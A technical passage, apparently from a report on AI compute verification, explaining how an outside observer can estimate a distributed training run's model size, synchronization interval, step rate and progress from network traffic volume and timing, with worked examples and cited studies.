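An IPsec tunnel may carry all the traffic between two sites, so the observer has to separate the training run from everything else. Suppose the tunnel in the running example also carries a steady 100 Gb/s of other traffic. With synchronization every 24 steps, the run averages 26.7 Gb/s, only about a fifth of the tunnel's long-term average. But a synchronization burst fills the link to 1,600 Gb/s, so an observer who takes a reading every second can easily see the burst and subtract the background. If the background changes by 10 Gb/s during the burst without the observer noticing, the estimate of the update's size is off by about 5 GB, or less than 1%.

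Other mixtures are harder to separate. A synchronization followed directly by a checkpoint would look like one 3,200 GB transfer. Two similar runs, each with a 240-second cycle, could look like a single run with a 120-second cycle if their bursts alternated evenly. A paced, streamed run adds a constant 26.7 Gb/s to the total, which the observer has no obvious way to distinguish from other steady traffic.

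The opposite problem arises if the operator splits the run's traffic over several fibers. The example's 1.6-terabit link might consist of four 400-gigabit signals, each on its own fiber. If the equipment divides the data evenly, an observer on one fiber records the correct timing but only 200 GB per burst, a quarter of the true volume. An observer who knows that there are four fibers can correct for this. But routers often assign each connection to a single path instead, and the traffic on one fiber is then a poor guide to the total volume, though still a much better guide to the timing of the bursts.

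### How often the observer takes a reading

An observer needs at least two readings per cycle to recognize a repeating pattern. The 240-second cycle in the example requires readings at most 120 seconds apart. For 10-second steps, the limit is 5 seconds, provided the data centers send something at every step.

Sampling right at the limit of two readings per cycle is risky. Byte counts taken every 120 seconds would normally alternate between 800 GB and zero. But if each burst were half finished when the observer took a reading, every count would be 400 GB and the cycle would not show in the data.

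Five-minute averages are worse because they replace the real cycle with a false one. Suppose the bursts start at 0, 240, 480, 720 and 960 seconds. The first five-minute window contains two bursts and the next three contain one each. The averages are therefore 42.7, 21.3, 21.3 and 21.3 Gb/s, and the sequence repeats every 20 minutes. This effect is called aliasing, and the period of the false cycle follows from the difference between the two frequencies:

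1/240 − 1/300 = 1/1,200.

An observer who took the 1,200-second cycle at face value would conclude that the sites synchronize every 120 steps instead of every 24.

The false cycle is also faint. Averaging over a window of length T reduces the strength of a wave with period P to

|sin(πT/P) ÷ (πT/P)|,

which for T = 300 and P = 240 is about 18%. The original traffic swings between almost nothing and 1,600 Gb/s, the averages only between 21 and 43 Gb/s. On a shared link, ordinary changes in other traffic could easily cover such a small swing. An observer who can choose the reading interval can test for aliasing by changing it, since a real cycle keeps its period and a false one usually does not.

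Counters read every five minutes still measure the total volume correctly, because they count every byte. The mean of their readings is 26.7 Gb/s, which is the correct average rate.

Sampling packets loses less information than sampling time. Many routers record only a fraction of packets, for example one in 1,000. An 800 GB burst contains about 533 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so a router sampling at that rate would still record about 533,000 of them, and the random error in the estimated volume would be around 0.14%.

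Recording equipment seldom limits what an observer can record. A 1,500-byte packet takes 7.5 nanoseconds to pass on the example's link, and Cankaya lists a commercial device that records packet times to a tenth of a nanosecond. Most questions about a training run can be answered with far less precision. Counting bytes ten times a second would be enough to show the separate fragments of an unpaced streamed schedule, and at 8 bytes per count, the record would take up only 7 megabytes a day.

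### Taps that the operator accepts

Operators might agree to some observation, for instance under an international agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) includes network taps among six layers of verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed for the boundary between a data center and the outside world. The device is meant to help an inspector check that the operator ran only the work it declared.

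The device would compute hashes of all the data entering and leaving the building. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same code. The device would send the hashes to the inspector, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there could check the data against the declared work without showing it to the inspector. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspector, so the operator could confirm that only hashes leave.

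The plan can still work when traffic is encrypted, because the operator usually has the keys. Cankaya and colleagues expect traffic to arrive at the data center encrypted and place their device just behind the gateway that decrypts it. Cankaya's own research note assumes that decryption often happens earlier, so traffic is already readable at the boundary. If the operator also encrypts links inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted data. The operator stores the session keys with its records, and the secure facility can decrypt the data once those keys are no longer in use.

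This does not work if the keys never leave a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. If the chip discards the keys after a session, nobody can decrypt the recording later. Cankaya regards such encryption as the exception today, since most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks. He expects it to spread with Nvidia's newer hardware.

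The design is mainly intended for chatbot traffic, and a training link would generate much more data for the operator to keep. Each site in the running example sends 288 terabytes a day if it synchronizes every 24 steps, and 6.9 petabytes if it synchronizes at every step. The operator could try to recompute old updates instead of storing them, but any numerical difference would change the hash. Cankaya proposes recording random samples of the even heavier traffic between chips inside a data center.

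Capacity and cost look manageable by comparison. Cankaya estimates that hardware to handle 60 terabits per second, almost 40 times the capacity of the example's link, would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the cost of a data center with 200,000 GPUs. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of comparable taps to record trading. No one has built the complete device for AI data centers yet, and its designers say it still needs testing.

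In the version Cankaya describes, the inspector also logs packet headers and precise times. The inspector would therefore have a more complete record of a run's rhythm than most intruders could get, even without asking the operator for the data behind a hash.

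## Estimating the parameter count from traffic volume

An observer who can count the bytes of each exchange can run the traffic calculation backward. The forward calculation multiplies the parameter count by the bytes sent per parameter and by the sending factor f, which is the number of update-sized copies that each site sends (1 for two sites). Rearranged, it becomes

parameters = (bytes recorded per round − overhead) ÷ (bytes per parameter × f).

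A round is one cycle of local training followed by synchronization of the whole model. The observer can measure the byte count closely, but the operator chooses the two quantities in the divisor, and the observer can't determine them from volume alone. Guessing them causes most of the error in the estimate.

### Counting the bytes of one round

The observer first has to find where each round begins and ends. In the running example with H = 24, the link is nearly silent for 236 of every 240 seconds, so the observer can count a round from the start of one burst to the start of the next. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identified bursts this way on a cluster of seven GPUs, using traffic recorded with the packet-capture program tcpdump.

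The observer then adds up the traffic in one direction only. Both sites send at the same time and f counts what one of them sends, so adding both directions would double the estimate. Recording both is still useful, because unequal totals suggest that the exchange is more complicated than the formula assumes.

The observer next subtracts the overhead. Suppose the software sends its data over TCP, the usual protocol for reliable transfer, in packets of 1,500 bytes. The Internet and TCP headers take up 40 bytes, which leaves 1,460 for model data. Ethernet adds 18 bytes around the packet and MACsec adds up to 32, so the frame on the fiber is up to 1,550 bytes long, including up to 90 bytes of overhead. Many data centers use packets of 9,000 bytes, which carry much more data with the same overhead. An IPsec tunnel adds slightly more overhead because it requires a second Internet header.

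| Encryption | Overhead with 1,500-byte packets | Overhead with 9,000-byte packets |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| IPsec tunnel | 8.0% | 1.3% |

With MACsec, an 800 GB update shows up as 849 GB of traffic in small packets or 808 GB in large ones. The observer can record frame sizes and so knows which correction to apply. Retransmitted packets count twice, but they add very little on a good link.

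The ResNet-50 recordings by Luangsomboon and colleagues allow a rough test of the method. At 4 bytes per parameter, the measured traffic implies 26.6 million parameters, about 4% more than the model has. Ordinary unencrypted headers would account for almost exactly this difference. The inputs are rounded, so the close match is partly luck. The test also assumes that the observer knows the number of bytes per parameter.

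### One volume, four model sizes

An observer without that knowledge has to consider a wide range of parameter counts. The table gives the counts that 800 GB of model data per round could correspond to, for two sites and for four sites that exchange updates in a ring.

| Bytes per parameter | Two sites (f = 1) | Four sites (f = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (32 bits) | 200 billion | 133 billion |
| 2 (16 bits) | 400 billion | 267 billion |
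| 1 (8 bits) | 800 billion | 533 billion |
| 0.5 (4 bits) | 1.6 trillion | 1.07 trillion |

All four formats are realistic. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) reports tests of exchanges at 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. Federated learning studies often assume 4 bytes per trainable parameter. Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used this figure to calculate update size in *FLARE*, a study of encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, and Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) did the same for mobile networks in *FLINT*. In the running example, this assumption would give half the true parameter count.

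The precision at which the chips compute doesn't determine how many bytes the sites send per parameter. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a system that calculates gradients with 32-bit numbers but sends each outer gradient value in 4 bits, with one bit for the sign, three for the exponent and none for the mantissa. The receiving site then adds the values at 32 bits. The compression applies to each site's own update, before any summing. If two sites used a ring and compressed only these first messages, but sent the finished sums at 32 bits, the average would be 2.25 bytes per parameter, which is in none of the rows.

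### Sites, links and fragments

The number of sites affects the estimate less than the numeric format does. With four sites in a ring, a 400-billion-parameter model sends 1,200 GB from each site per round, and an observer who believes there are two sites would estimate 600 billion parameters. Because f stays below 2 in a ring of any length, this mistake can never double the estimate.

Timings from the small cluster fit the ring formula reasonably well. Avesani and colleagues measured 170 milliseconds of gradient exchange per step with two GPUs, 250 with four and 340 with seven. The time grew by a factor of 1.47 from two GPUs to four, where the formula predicts 1.5, and doubled from two to seven, where it predicts 1.71. Counting bytes is safer than timing bursts, because delays and slow machines lengthen an exchange without adding data.

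The factor f is different for other ways of organizing the exchange. In a tree, the outer sites send their updates to a central site, which sends the result back, so each link carries one full copy in each direction regardless of the number of sites. If every site sends its whole update to all the others, f is N − 1, or 3 for four sites, but an observer on one of a site's three separate outgoing links would record only one copy.

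A technique called ZeRO-3 raises the factor even with two sites. Each chip stores only a share of the parameters and fetches the rest when it needs them, which increases total traffic to about 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. If an operator split the parameters between two sites this way, the volume per step would match that of a four-site ring. Most operators would probably avoid this on a long link, because the chips can't continue until the missing parameters arrive.

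Links that the observer doesn't know about make the estimate too low. An observer who has tapped only one of four equally loaded fibers would estimate 100 billion parameters for the running example.

Mistaking a fragment for the whole model causes a much larger error. When the software synchronizes the model in 24 fragments, each exchange carries 33.3 GB. An observer who treats one exchange as a full round would estimate 16.7 billion parameters, 1/24 of the true count. In small models, the fragment containing the embedding is larger than the others, so the observer can avoid this error by counting the exchanges from one embedding fragment to the next. In the running example, the observer would have to look for slight differences in size that repeat every 24 exchanges.

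If the software paces the fragments evenly, there are no separate exchanges to count. The observer measures only a steady 3.33 GB per second and has to multiply it by an assumed round length. With 10-second steps and 2 bytes per parameter, a round of H = 24 steps gives 400 billion parameters, H = 100 gives 1.7 trillion and H = 500 gives 8.3 trillion. H = 500 is plausible, since Kryś and colleagues note that low-communication methods often reduce synchronization by as much as a factor of 500.

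### Updates that leave out part of the model

The estimates so far assume that every parameter crosses the link once per round, but some methods send less. With sparsification, a site sends only the largest entries of its update and their positions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lists sparsification among the techniques that developers can usually combine with DiLoCo. If the sites in the example sent 1% of the entries, with 2 bytes for each value and 4 for its position, a round would take 24 GB. An observer who assumed a complete update at 2 bytes per parameter would estimate 12 billion parameters, about 1/33 of the actual number.

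Training only part of a model has a similar effect. Developers often adapt a finished model by freezing its parameters and training a small set of additional ones. The sites then need to exchange only the additional parameters, which is why the rule in the two federated learning studies refers to trainable parameters. If the example's operator adapted its 400-billion-parameter model by training additional parameters equal to 1% of that number, a round would carry 8 GB, as much as in full training of a 4-billion-parameter model. An observer could correctly estimate the number of parameters being trained but would learn nothing about the size of the rest of the model.

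### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain alternative blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token (a word or piece of a word) and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The number of parameters that process any one token, called the active parameter count, is therefore much smaller than the model's total parameter count.

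Traffic from a mixture-of-experts model normally reflects its total parameter count. Each token reaches only a few experts, but a round of training involves many millions of tokens, so practically all the experts change and the sites have to synchronize them all. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates DiLoCo's traffic from the shared parameters plus those of every expert.

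Suppose the 400 billion parameters of the running example belonged to a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion shared parameters and 380 billion in experts, and each token used 30 billion in all. A round would still carry 800 GB, so the observer could estimate the total correctly but couldn't tell the model from a dense one. That matters to a regulator because training computation depends mainly on the parameters each token uses. Treating the model as dense would overstate the computation by a factor of about 13.

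In SPES, a training method from Zhang and colleagues, a machine's outgoing traffic understates the size of the model. Each machine trains the shared parameters and its own subset of experts, and leaves the other experts frozen until the next synchronization. It sends only what it has trained, then receives the complete updated model. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 experts on 16 machines, this reduced total communication by 33.3% compared with DiLoCo. The incoming half of the traffic stayed the same, so the whole saving came from the outgoing half, and each machine sent only about a third of the model. An observer could estimate the model's full size from incoming traffic, but outgoing traffic would give only about a third of it.

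Two sites that applied the same idea without a central server would leave no such clue. Each would send the 20 billion shared parameters and its own 190 billion expert parameters, or 420 GB, and would need only the same amount back. Traffic would be equal in both directions and would suggest a model of 210 billion parameters.

Inside a data center, developers often store each expert in only one place. According to *Communicate the Change* (2026), the usual arrangement divides the experts among the chips and copies all other parameters to every chip. The chips then send each token's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes, to the chosen expert and back. If an operator divided the experts between two sites, the experts' parameters would never need to cross the link, and synchronization would carry only the 20 billion shared parameters, or 40 GB.

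The activations, however, would overwhelm the example's link. A batch might have 16 million tokens, with 16,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, and pass through 60 layers with experts. If each token goes to one expert and half of the tokens need an expert at the other site, each site sends 128 GB per exchange. Each layer requires four exchanges, two while the model processes the batch and two while the software computes the gradient, so a step sends 30.7 terabytes in each direction. At full speed, the link would take over two and a half minutes to carry the traffic of a 10-second step. An observer who knows the link's capacity can therefore rule out this arrangement unless the operator has drastically reduced the traffic. *HybridEP* (2025) proposes a way to do this for experts in different data centers, in which chips can fetch some experts' parameters instead of sending tokens to them.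 The volume then depends on both token data and expert size, and the inversion formula doesn't apply to either.

Activations can also mislead an observer when the model is dense. In pipeline parallelism, one site holds the first layers and the other holds the rest. With the same batch, the first site would send 512 GB of activations at every step, and the second would return the same amount of gradient data. The link can easily carry this traffic, which looks like a synchronization of 256 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. But the volume depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers, so doubling the batch would double the estimate even though the parameter count stayed the same.

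### Narrowing the range

Recording more rounds makes the byte count more precise, but it doesn't help convert bytes to parameters. Suppose random losses and background traffic change the count by about 1% from one round to the next. The running example completes 10,800 rounds in 30 days, and averaging them would reduce the random error to about 0.01%, or 40 million parameters in an estimate of 400 billion. But the month of recording wouldn't help determine which of the four number formats the run uses. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that is the same in every round, such as one caused by an unseen fiber.

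Published methods narrow the estimate somewhat. Compression to 4 bits has worked well in tests and compression to 2 bits has not, so an observer might assume between 0.5 and 4 bytes per parameter, which is still an eightfold range. If the developer's researchers have published the format they use, the range may shrink to one row of the table, but the developer may train its largest model with a different method.

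A round parameter estimate is very little help in identifying the format, even though companies often describe their models with round numbers such as 70 or 400 billion parameters. The formats differ by factors of two, so if 400 billion is round, 200 and 800 billion are too. A round estimate is better evidence about the number of sites, because a factor of 1.5 turns 400 billion into 267 billion. Even then it is weak evidence, because real models rarely have exactly their advertised size.

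An observer who knows the link's capacity and a burst's duration can calculate the most data the burst could contain. At 1.6 terabits per second, a 4-second burst holds at most 800 GB. Capacity is also a hint about compression. A streamed schedule at 4 bits would need only 6.7 Gb/s on average, so a company that planned to use one would have less reason to pay for such a fast link, though it might want the capacity for something else.

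An observer can learn more when a site fails and recovers. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a recovering site receives three numbers per parameter, usually of 2 or 4 bytes each, for a total of 6 to 12 bytes. If the observer records a recovery transfer of 2,400 GB, the model has between 200 and 400 billion parameters. This rules out the two largest sizes in the table's two-site column, unless the operator compresses the recovery data as well.

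An earlier run by the same developer would be the best guide. Suppose the observer recorded 200 GB per round from that run, and the company later published the model's size as 100 billion parameters. If the observer records 800 GB per round from the new run, its model is four times as large. The observer doesn't need to know the number format, the sending factor or how many fibers are missing from the recording, as long as these are the same in both runs.

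Without such help, the volume gives only a lower bound on the parameter count, because an operator can always send less than the full update. If the 800 GB consists of one model's parameters or gradients, at no more than 4 bytes each and with a sending factor below 2, the model has more than 100 billion parameters.

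## Reading the interval, the step rate and the events of a run from timing

An observer needs less outside knowledge to interpret the traffic's timing than its volume. The number of bytes per parameter doesn't affect the spacing of the bursts, and a tap on one of four fibers usually records the same spacing as a tap on all of them. From the times alone, an observer can estimate how long a round lasts and notice when the schedule changes. It is harder to infer the synchronization interval or how far the run has progressed.

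### Autocorrelation: comparing the traffic with a shifted copy

In the running example with H = 24, a graph of the traffic would show a burst every 240 seconds. Real recordings also contain other traffic, missing readings and irregular bursts, so the observer needs a calculation that finds the period. Autocorrelation slides a copy of the recording along the original and measures how well the two match at each shift, or lag. If x(t) is the number of bytes in reading t, L is the number of readings and μ is their mean, the autocorrelation at lag k is

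r(k) = Σ (x(t) − μ)(x(t + k) − μ) ÷ Σ (x(t) − μ)².

The sum in the numerator runs from t = 1 to L − k, and the sum in the denominator runs from t = 1 to L. The result is 1 at lag 0. It is close to 1 at lags where bursts in the copy line up with bursts in the original, and close to 0 at lags where none do.

For a day of the example's traffic with one reading per second, r is 0.75 at a lag of 1 second, because three of the four seconds of each burst overlap. It falls to −0.02 at 120 seconds and rises to 0.997 at 240 seconds. Similar peaks follow at 480 and 720 seconds, so the observer takes the first peak, at 240 seconds, as the interval.

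*GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) uses this formula to measure step durations on an Alibaba cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs. Its software logs each communication call that the training program makes and finds the first lag at which r exceeds 0.95. That lag is the number of calls in one step, and the calls' timestamps give the step's duration. An outsider has only byte counts and would need to adapt the rule. With ten readings per second, neighboring readings within a burst are so alike that r is already 0.97 at a lag of 0.1 seconds. The outsider should therefore search for a period only after r has first dropped to about zero.

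### The periodogram: testing one frequency at a time

The periodogram looks for the same regularity by frequency. For each trial frequency f, the observer multiplies the recording by a cosine wave and a sine wave of that frequency, adds up the products and squares the two totals:

P(f) = (1/L) × [(Σ x(t) cos 2πft)² + (Σ x(t) sin 2πft)²].

If the bursts always arrive at the same point of the wave, the products add up and P(f) is large. If they arrive at many different points, positive and negative products cancel and P(f) is small. A plot of P(f) over many frequencies has a peak at each frequency that the traffic contains.

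The readings don't have to be evenly spaced. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (VanderPlas, 2017) explains a version of the method that astronomers use for irregular observations. In its example, astronomers measured an object's brightness 280 times over five and a half years. The periodogram shows that the brightness repeats every 2.58 hours, which nobody could see from a plot of the readings. An observer whose recording of the traffic has gaps could use the same version.

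A longer recording gives a sharper peak. According to *The Multivariate Extension of the Lomb-Scargle Method* (2020), the width of a peak in frequency is 1/T, where T is the length of the recording. For a period P, this corresponds to a width of about

P² ÷ T.

In the running example, a day of recording covers 360 rounds and gives the period to a width of 240² ÷ 86,400, or about 0.7 seconds. With one hour of recording, the width would be 16 seconds. Longer rounds are harder to measure precisely. With H = 500, a round would last 83 minutes, a day would contain only 17 rounds, and the width would be almost 5 minutes.

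The observer can do better than these figures if the traffic has a single clean rhythm. With more readings, the observer can locate the top of a peak more precisely than the peak's width, although two periods that are too close together may still merge into one peak. The observer could also time the first and last bursts of the day to a tenth of a second and divide the time between them by the number of rounds. The error in the average period would then be less than a thousandth of a second.

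The steps themselves vary by more than that. *Holmes*, which draws on measurements from tens of thousands of GPUs, reports that some training steps took more than twice as long as normal. Suppose one step in 100 took 20 seconds in the running example. The average round would last 242.4 seconds, but 79% of rounds would contain no slow step and still last 240 seconds. The most common gap between bursts is therefore a better guide to the schedule than the average gap.

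### Separating the step from the round

From a 240-second period, an observer can learn only the product of H and the step duration. The bursts would come at the same times whether the sites took 24 steps of 10 seconds, 48 steps of 5 seconds or 100 steps of 2.4 seconds between them.

The harmonics of the period look as if they might help. As VanderPlas explains, a regular series of pulses produces evenly spaced peaks at every multiple of its basic frequency. In the example, the 24th multiple of 1/240 is exactly one cycle per 10 seconds, which is the step rate. But a peak would appear there whatever the step duration was, just as peaks appear at the 48th and 100th multiples. The heights of the peaks depend on the burst instead. For a burst of w seconds, the strength of the nth harmonic is proportional to

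|sin(πnw/P) ÷ (πnw/P)|.

With 4-second bursts, the first harmonic to disappear is the 60th. An observer could work out the burst length from this, but not the step length.

An observer can see the step duration if the sites send something at individual steps. When the sites stream the model in 24 fragments without pacing, a burst leaves every 10 seconds, so the strongest peaks in the traffic's spectrum are at multiples of 1/10 Hz. The fragments differ somewhat in size, and the sequence of sizes repeats every 240-second round, which adds weaker peaks at multiples of 1/240 Hz. Without these size differences, the observer could not detect the round. An observer who finds both periods can divide 240 by 10 to get the number of fragments, 24.

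This gives H only if a fragment leaves at every step. With 12 fragments, one at every second step, the bursts would be 20 seconds apart, and the observer would wrongly conclude that H was 12 and that steps took 20 seconds. An irregular arrangement reveals more. If the software sent 16 fragments, at two of every three steps, the gaps between bursts would alternate between 10 and 20 seconds. Although this pattern would repeat every 30 seconds, every burst would fall on a 10-second grid, and the 10-second peak would have four times the power of the 30-second one. The observer could then conclude that a step lasts 10 seconds, or 10 seconds divided by a whole number, such as 5 seconds.

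A change in H provides a similar clue, because every interval is a whole number of steps. If the interval lengthened from 240 to 260 seconds while the step time stayed the same, the 20-second difference would also have to be a whole number of steps. That would rule out a step time of 2.4 seconds but not one of 5 seconds.

Small messages might expose the step rate directly. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, learners send a report of about 400 bytes after every step, which would produce much shorter frames than model data does. If the learner and the synchronizer are at different sites, an observer who records frame sizes could look for short frames that recur at regular intervals. This follows from the published algorithm, but the paper does not test it.

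### Periods in recorded training traffic

In *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, Dai, Guo and Wang (2024) extracted step durations from the traffic of three desktop computers on a 1-gigabit network. Two of them trained a model, and the third collected their updates and sent back new parameters. The machines synchronized at every step, so each round was one step. After a training machine receives the last of the new parameters, it runs the model on its next batch and has nothing to send until the first gradients are ready. The researchers call this gap the silent period.

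A recording contains many other gaps, some of them just as long. For instance, the collecting machine pauses to copy parameters in its memory before it answers a request. Dai and colleagues therefore treated the two directions of traffic as separate streams and looked for times when both were silent. They described each candidate by the start, end and duration of the gap in each direction, and by ratios between these values. A clustering algorithm then sorted the candidates into groups with similar values, usually two or three. True silent periods all last about equally long, so the researchers kept the group that varied least and discarded the others as outliers. A periodogram of the silent periods gave these results, each an average over three recordings:

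| Model | Training images | Period (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 8.6 |
| VGG13 | CIFAR-10 | 10.6 |
| MLP-1 | CIFAR-10 | 11.4 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 14.6 |
| ZFNet | Caltech-101 | 27.9 |
| AlexNet | Caltech-101 | 31.6 |

The three VGG models have 11, 13 and 16 layers with parameters, and the period increases with the number of layers. AlexNet, which was trained on a different image dataset, took more than twice as long per step as VGG16 even though it is smaller. The period therefore depends on the model, the data and the speed of the machines. An observer who doesn't know the data and the machines cannot work out the model's size from the period.

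Larger systems have a similar rhythm. In *SkeletonHunter*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied training jobs on a cloud platform with more than 40,000 GPUs, where a round typically lasts about 30 seconds. They read the traffic counters once a second. Over 15 minutes, a typical job produced regular peaks with very little traffic in between. Each reading was an average over a second, so the counters showed peaks of up to 15 gigabits per second when the true peaks were close to the full speed of the network cards. Averaging distorts the height of a burst much more than its timing.

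*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the most precise result. It reconstructed the step-by-step timeline of a 1,024-GPU job from network records alone, using the fact that every step ends with an exchange of gradients. The reconstruction differed from the training software's logs by at most 0.3%, or 0.03 seconds for a 10-second step.

Both teams had separate records for each machine, as a platform operator would. An observer of an encrypted tunnel sees only the total traffic, which is harder to interpret. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of another AI cluster, reports for example that the cluster's switch counters also included traffic from a second job on six machines, so the researchers could not attribute the totals to either job. They read the counters once a minute, which smoothed out the shorter bursts.

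### Finding the moment when a schedule changes

A period describes a schedule that stays the same. To find when the schedule changes, an observer can use change-point detection, which divides a series of readings into stretches of constant behavior. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a version that works while the data are still arriving. The demonstrations include the dates of British coal mining disasters and the daily returns of the Dow Jones stock index.

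The method keeps a probability for each possible length r of the current stretch, meaning the number of readings since the last change. When a new reading arrives, the stretch either continues, so that r grows by one, or ends, so that r returns to zero. The observer sets h, the chance of a change at any one reading, in advance. The calculation for each r is then

- stretch continues: P(r) × p(r) × (1 − h)
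- stretch ends: P(r) × p(r) × h

where p(r) is the probability of the new reading, judging by the last r readings. For r = 0 there are no such readings, so p(0) comes from a broad guess about what a new schedule might look like. The observer adds up the results for all the stretches that end, and finally rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

In the running example, suppose the observer measures how long each round lasts. Rounds usually last 240 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, the observer expects one schedule change a day (h = 1/360), and a new schedule could have rounds of anything from 100 to 1,000 seconds. If one step takes 20 seconds instead of 10, the round lasts 250 seconds. A round that long is so unusual under the old schedule that the probability of a change jumps to 81%. Another 250-second round would make a change practically certain, while a 240-second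 round would bring the probability back below 1%.

Wu and colleagues found that the method by itself raises many false alarms on real training jobs, because step durations fluctuate for ordinary reasons such as memory clean-up or training texts of uneven length. They therefore compare the average step duration before and after each suspected change and ignore differences of less than 10%. With this check, their system diagnosed 498 of 499 test jobs correctly. But it was designed to detect serious slowdowns, and an observer of a synchronization schedule would need a finer check, because a change from H = 24 to H = 26 lengthens the rounds by only 8%.

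### Events and their rival explanations

Several events in the life of a run would change the traffic in the example, but each change could also have another cause.

| Event | What the observer would record | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | bursts begin on a quiet link, 240 seconds apart | a short test of the software |
| End of the run | the bursts stop and don't return | the operator has moved the run to another link |
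| Crash and restart | the bursts stop, then resume at the old spacing | planned maintenance |
| Checkpoint | an extra 2,400 GB in one direction | a backup of other data |
| Larger batch | the same 800 GB per burst, with longer gaps | a longer synchronization interval |
| New interval | the same 800 GB per burst, with longer or shorter gaps | a different batch size or chip speed |
| Third site joins | bursts grow from 800 to 1,067 GB | a new run with a model one third larger |

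Short tests are common. On the platform that Liu and colleagues studied, more than half of the containers (isolated software environments in which jobs run) lasted less than an hour, and users often ran small ones for debugging. Most jobs also took a few minutes to start all their containers, and the slowest took up to 10, so the first exchanges may be irregular. An observer who sees regular bursts for a whole day can be much more confident that a serious run has begun.

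The size of a checkpoint is better evidence than its timing. Backups can also run every hour, but one would be exactly three times as large as a synchronization burst only by coincidence. The ratio depends on the precision at which the operator stores the optimizer's statistics. The time of day may help distinguish maintenance from crashes, because operators can schedule maintenance for a convenient hour, whereas crashes happen at any time. After a crash, the observer might also see a large one-way transfer as one site restores its state from the other.

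Burst size also helps reveal when a third site joins. In a ring of three, each site sends 4/3 of an update, which is 1,067 GB in the example. A new number format is unlikely to produce this size, since the usual formats differ by factors of two. A new run with 533 billion parameters would produce bursts of the same size, but it would probably begin after a pause.

A larger batch is much harder to distinguish from a longer interval. If the operator doubles the batch and keeps the same chips, each step takes about twice as long and the round lengthens from 240 to 480 seconds. Changing H from 24 to 48 lengthens the round by the same amount. Fragments don't necessarily help distinguish the two, because with 24 fragments the bursts would be 20 seconds apart in both cases. If the operator adds chips in proportion to the batch, the steps still take 10 seconds, so the larger batch doesn't affect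 the timing.

A fault can also lengthen the gaps. Wu and colleagues examined 27 jobs that each used at least 512 GPUs in July 2024. Sixteen of them slowed down, mostly because of network congestion, for an average of 72 minutes at a time. That is as long as 18 rounds in the example, enough for any change-point method to report a new schedule. In the worst phase of one 1,024-GPU job, an overheating GPU and a congested network together reduced training to 10% of its normal speed, which would stretch a 240-second round to 40 minutes. Some slowdowns on the cluster lasted nearly ten hours, so an observer might have to wait most of a day before concluding that the operator had chosen a new batch size or interval.

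### Telling training from inference

The observer may not know that the traffic comes from training. In *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues tested whether encrypted traffic can distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model. They set up a server and two clients on small Nvidia Jetson computers. The clients trained two models with federated learning, one to recognize images and one to recognize human activities from sensor data. For inference, the system ran YOLO, which detects objects in images.

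The researchers recorded the traffic and calculated features such as volume, speed, delay and the ratio of uploads to downloads. They used one classifier to separate training from inference based on these features, and a second to sort the training traffic into four phases: downloading the common model, training locally, uploading the result and evaluating the new model.

The first classifier was right in 100% of cases and the second in 95.9%. The second classifier recognized local training and uploads almost perfectly. In nearly all its mistakes, it confused downloads with evaluations. It correctly identified 89% of the downloads and 96% of the evaluations. Oyaniyi and colleagues suggest that a small download can look much like the exchanges during an evaluation.

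The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the training and inference runs used different models. The classifier may have learned to recognize YOLO's traffic rather than inference in general, so a fairer test would use one model for both. One of the result tables also lists 836 correct and 836 false detections of downloads for clients that train out of step with each other, which doesn't fit the 97.3% accuracy in the same table.

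An observer should not need a classifier to tell training from chatbot traffic on a link like the one in the example. The training run sends 800 GB in both directions at once, every 240 seconds, day and night, while the number of chatbot requests changes over the day with users' habits. An observer is more likely to confuse training with scheduled copying between storage systems, which can be just as large and regular. But copying usually sends most of its data one way, whereas synchronization between two sites sends about the same amount in each direction.

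### How far the run has progressed

A competitor would probably most like to know when the run will finish. The traffic gives a good count of the steps so far. An observer who knows that a step takes 10 seconds can calculate that the example run completes 8,640 steps a day and 259,200 in 30 days. Crashes make this count slightly too high, because a run repeats some steps when it restarts from a checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, a single crash can make the run repeat up to 360 steps.

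The observer can't tell from the step count how many steps the developer has planned. They could estimate the total from earlier runs, but public information about those can be inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues write that Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 54 days, while Liu and colleagues give more than three months for the same model. After 30 days, a 54-day run would be 56% complete, while a run of more than three months would be no more than a third complete.

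With outside knowledge of the computing power, the observer can also estimate how much data the model has processed. A common rule for dense models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

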